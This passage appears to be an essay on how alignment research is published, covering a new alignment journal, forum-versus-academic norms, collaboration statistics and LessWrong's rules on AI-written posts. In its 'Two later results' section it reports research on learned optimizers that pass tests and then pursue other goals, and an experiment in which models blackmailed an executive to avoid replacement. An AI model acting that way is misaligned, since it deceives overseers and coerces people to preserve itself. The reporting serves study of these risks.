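The plan also borrows from forums. The journal would announce each submission publicly so that anyone could volunteer to review it, and would normally name the reviewers after accepting a paper. The summaries are meant to save later readers from having to read through a long argument, which has long been a problem with comment threads.

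According to *The Alignment Journal*, by late summer 2026 it had begun inviting submissions from selected authors and planned to open submissions to everyone in October. It is unclear whether it met that date. Its senior editors include Vanessa Kosoy, a former MIRI research associate, and professors at MIT, Stanford and University College London. Christiano is on its advisory board.

The journal's editors want claims whose importance doesn't depend on any particular model, and its listed subjects include decision theory and agent foundations. Seventeen years after Dai's post, this kind of work may finally have a journal whose editors know its literature. Most of what AI companies publish would not qualify, because the editors reject benchmarks and most reports of what researchers found inside a model unless they come with a theoretical claim.

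### Two later results

Evan Hubinger, Chris van Merwijk and three colleagues began posting *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* in parts on the Alignment Forum on 31 May 2019, and put the full paper on arXiv on 5 June. They argued that training could produce a network that searches for ways to reach a goal of its own. That goal might match the trainers' goal during training but differ from it later, so the network could pass every test and then act in ways the trainers didn't want.

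By December, Matthew Barnett was arguing on the forums that the definition was too narrow, because a network might behave capably and harmfully in a new situation without searching for anything. A peer-reviewed demonstration came three years later in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Lauro Langosco, Jack Koch and colleagues trained a program on a video game in which a coin always lay at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the program often ran past it to the end, which showed that it had kept its skill at the game but learned the wrong goal.

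Laboratories can publish as quickly as bloggers. On 20 June 2025 Anthropic released *Agentic Misalignment*, by Aengus Lynch, Benjamin Wright and colleagues, on its own website, and an arXiv version followed in October. The researchers had 16 models from several companies handle email at an invented company. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs. Lynch and colleagues acknowledged that the scenario was artificial and that they knew of no such case in real use.

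Within weeks, Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute criticized this kind of research in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). They compared studies of scheming AI with attempts to teach language to apes in the 1960s and 1970s. They thought researchers in both fields had relied too much on striking anecdotes and too readily described behavior in terms of human motives.

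Public criticism came about as quickly in 2009, when Yudkowsky replied to Dai within 18 days. The clearest difference is that academics had to wait about five years for something they could comfortably cite on updateless decision theory, compared with less than a week for the 2019 paper.

Critics can also test claims themselves. Anthropic released the code for the blackmail experiment, so other people could change the scenario and rerun it on any model they had access to. They still could not examine how Anthropic had trained Claude, and once a company withdraws an old model, they can no longer repeat a test on it exactly.

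The venues are only part of the reason for this. By 2025 the field also had far more money, many more people whose job was to read and test such work, and models that could send an email. Nobody could have run either experiment in 2009. Both results are also unusually famous, and most posts and preprints attract much less attention.

### Did the insularity end?

Two recent studies measure the separation between research on AI safety, which includes alignment, and research on AI ethics, which is more concerned with fairness, accountability and present harms. Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences and used keywords and a language model to pick out the 6,442 on safety or ethics. They then mapped collaborations among the 4,564 authors with at least two of these papers and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. For safety researchers, 73.5%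 of collaborations were with other safety researchers, and for ethics researchers, 68.2% were with other ethics researchers.

The overall figure is higher than both of its parts because it combines the collaborations within each field but counts those across the divide only once. For each collaboration across the divide, there were about 2.8 within safety (0.735 / 0.265) and 2.1 within ethics (0.682 / 0.318), so 4.9 out of every 5.9 collaborations, or 83.1%, were within a field. The calculation works only if it leaves out everyone who had published on both subjects, and these people were 51% of the 4,564 authors.

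Half of the regular authors had at least some overlap with the other subject, so the field is less insular than the headline figure suggests. The divide is still real among the other half. If they had chosen partners at random, only about 50% of their collaborations would have stayed on one side. The connections between the two sides are also fragile, since 5% of the papers account for more than 85% of them.

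Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, looked at what papers discuss instead of who wrote them. They collected 1,780 papers on safety and 1,775 on ethics, and had a language model score how much each paper engaged with the other field and how much it combined the two fields' ideas. They classified 95.4% as "disengaged". Of the remaining 163 papers, 72 acknowledged the other field but kept to their own agenda, 59 tried to connect the two, and 32 mainly attacked the other side.

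Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions between the fields, but they also count papers that never mention those tensions, and a paper on a narrow technical method has no particular reason to mention them. It is hard to know whether 95.4% is unusual without the same count for another pair of neighboring fields. The study is better evidence that few people work on connecting the fields than that most people refuse to.

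Neither study measures the older boundary between forum writers and academics. But the field has outgrown the forums. Roytburg and Miller's data include 9,634 authors who had written only about safety, roughly a hundred times the membership of the Alignment Forum, and many of them may never have used LessWrong. The share of outsiders grew, as supporters of the forums had predicted. But by then foundations and companies were paying for the research, and newcomers could experiment on a model without first reading the Sequences, so the growth might have happened without any forum.

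Later venues also limit the topics they cover, though some of the limits have changed. The new journal has editors from several universities, but for now it is unlikely to review papers on the ethics, governance or social effects of AI, so an author who wanted to connect safety with ethics would probably have to publish elsewhere.

### Machine-written work and redacted evidence in 2026

All of these venues now have to handle text that takes almost no effort to write. On 1 October 2026 arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month, and called the limit a stopgap in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. Submissions had about doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September. Times Higher Education (2026) reported in *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* that they still rose to 42,152 in October. Few alignment researchers write more than 24 papers a year, so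 the limit will affect them less than the growing number of papers competing for readers.

LessWrong had faced the problem earlier. In 2025 a moderator estimated that 10 to 20 new users a day were submitting posts, apparently written by AI, about discovering hidden self-awareness in a chatbot. A colleague counted about eight a day for the latest month, up from less than one. *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* barred first-time writers from submitting any AI-written text but allowed established users to do so if they checked and edited it thoroughly.

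LessWrong had tightened its rules on AI-written text by March 2026. According to *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, authors must put text that an AI wrote or substantially edited into a labeled block. Software rejects posts that look too machine-written outside these blocks, even from established users. The moderators reason that readers treat a post as testimony. If someone asks an author why they are so confident of a claim, it does not help to learn that the author did not write the sentence and does not really believe it.

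Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected to the rule because he often dictates a draft, has a model tidy it and then edits it himself. He expected readers to skip anything with an AI label, and said he would have broken the rule or posted elsewhere. Moderators answered that his posts were fine and that their detector had scored them zero. Their answer was reasonable, but it makes the rule depend partly on whether moderators know and trust the author.

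Cranks are harder for forum readers to spot now than in 2017, when Dai argued that readers could do so easily. A moderator reported that many newer submissions describe plausible experiments on the inner workings of models, and that the team had disagreed about whether some of them were legitimate. The Alignment Journal plans to let authors and reviewers use AI freely and to hold them responsible for the result. It can be less strict about AI use than LessWrong because it intends to pay an expert to read each paper closely, while LessWrong depends on volunteers who have to decide in a minute whether a post is worth their time.

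Companies create the opposite problem when they publish too little. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, released its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR's staff had seen internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could speed up other developers. OpenAI explained that month in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it can also redact confidential information from its outside assessors' reports and ask them to delay publication.

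The Singularity Institute had given a similar reason for keeping its early research private. This time an outside group, METR, saw the evidence and could publish a conclusion, though readers still have to trust METR.

In July 2026, Navaie proposed epistemic norms, partly because people rarely check alignment research independently. Publishing more papers would not be enough to change that. Independently checking the evidence that Anthropic redacted would require a second evaluator with the same access as METR.
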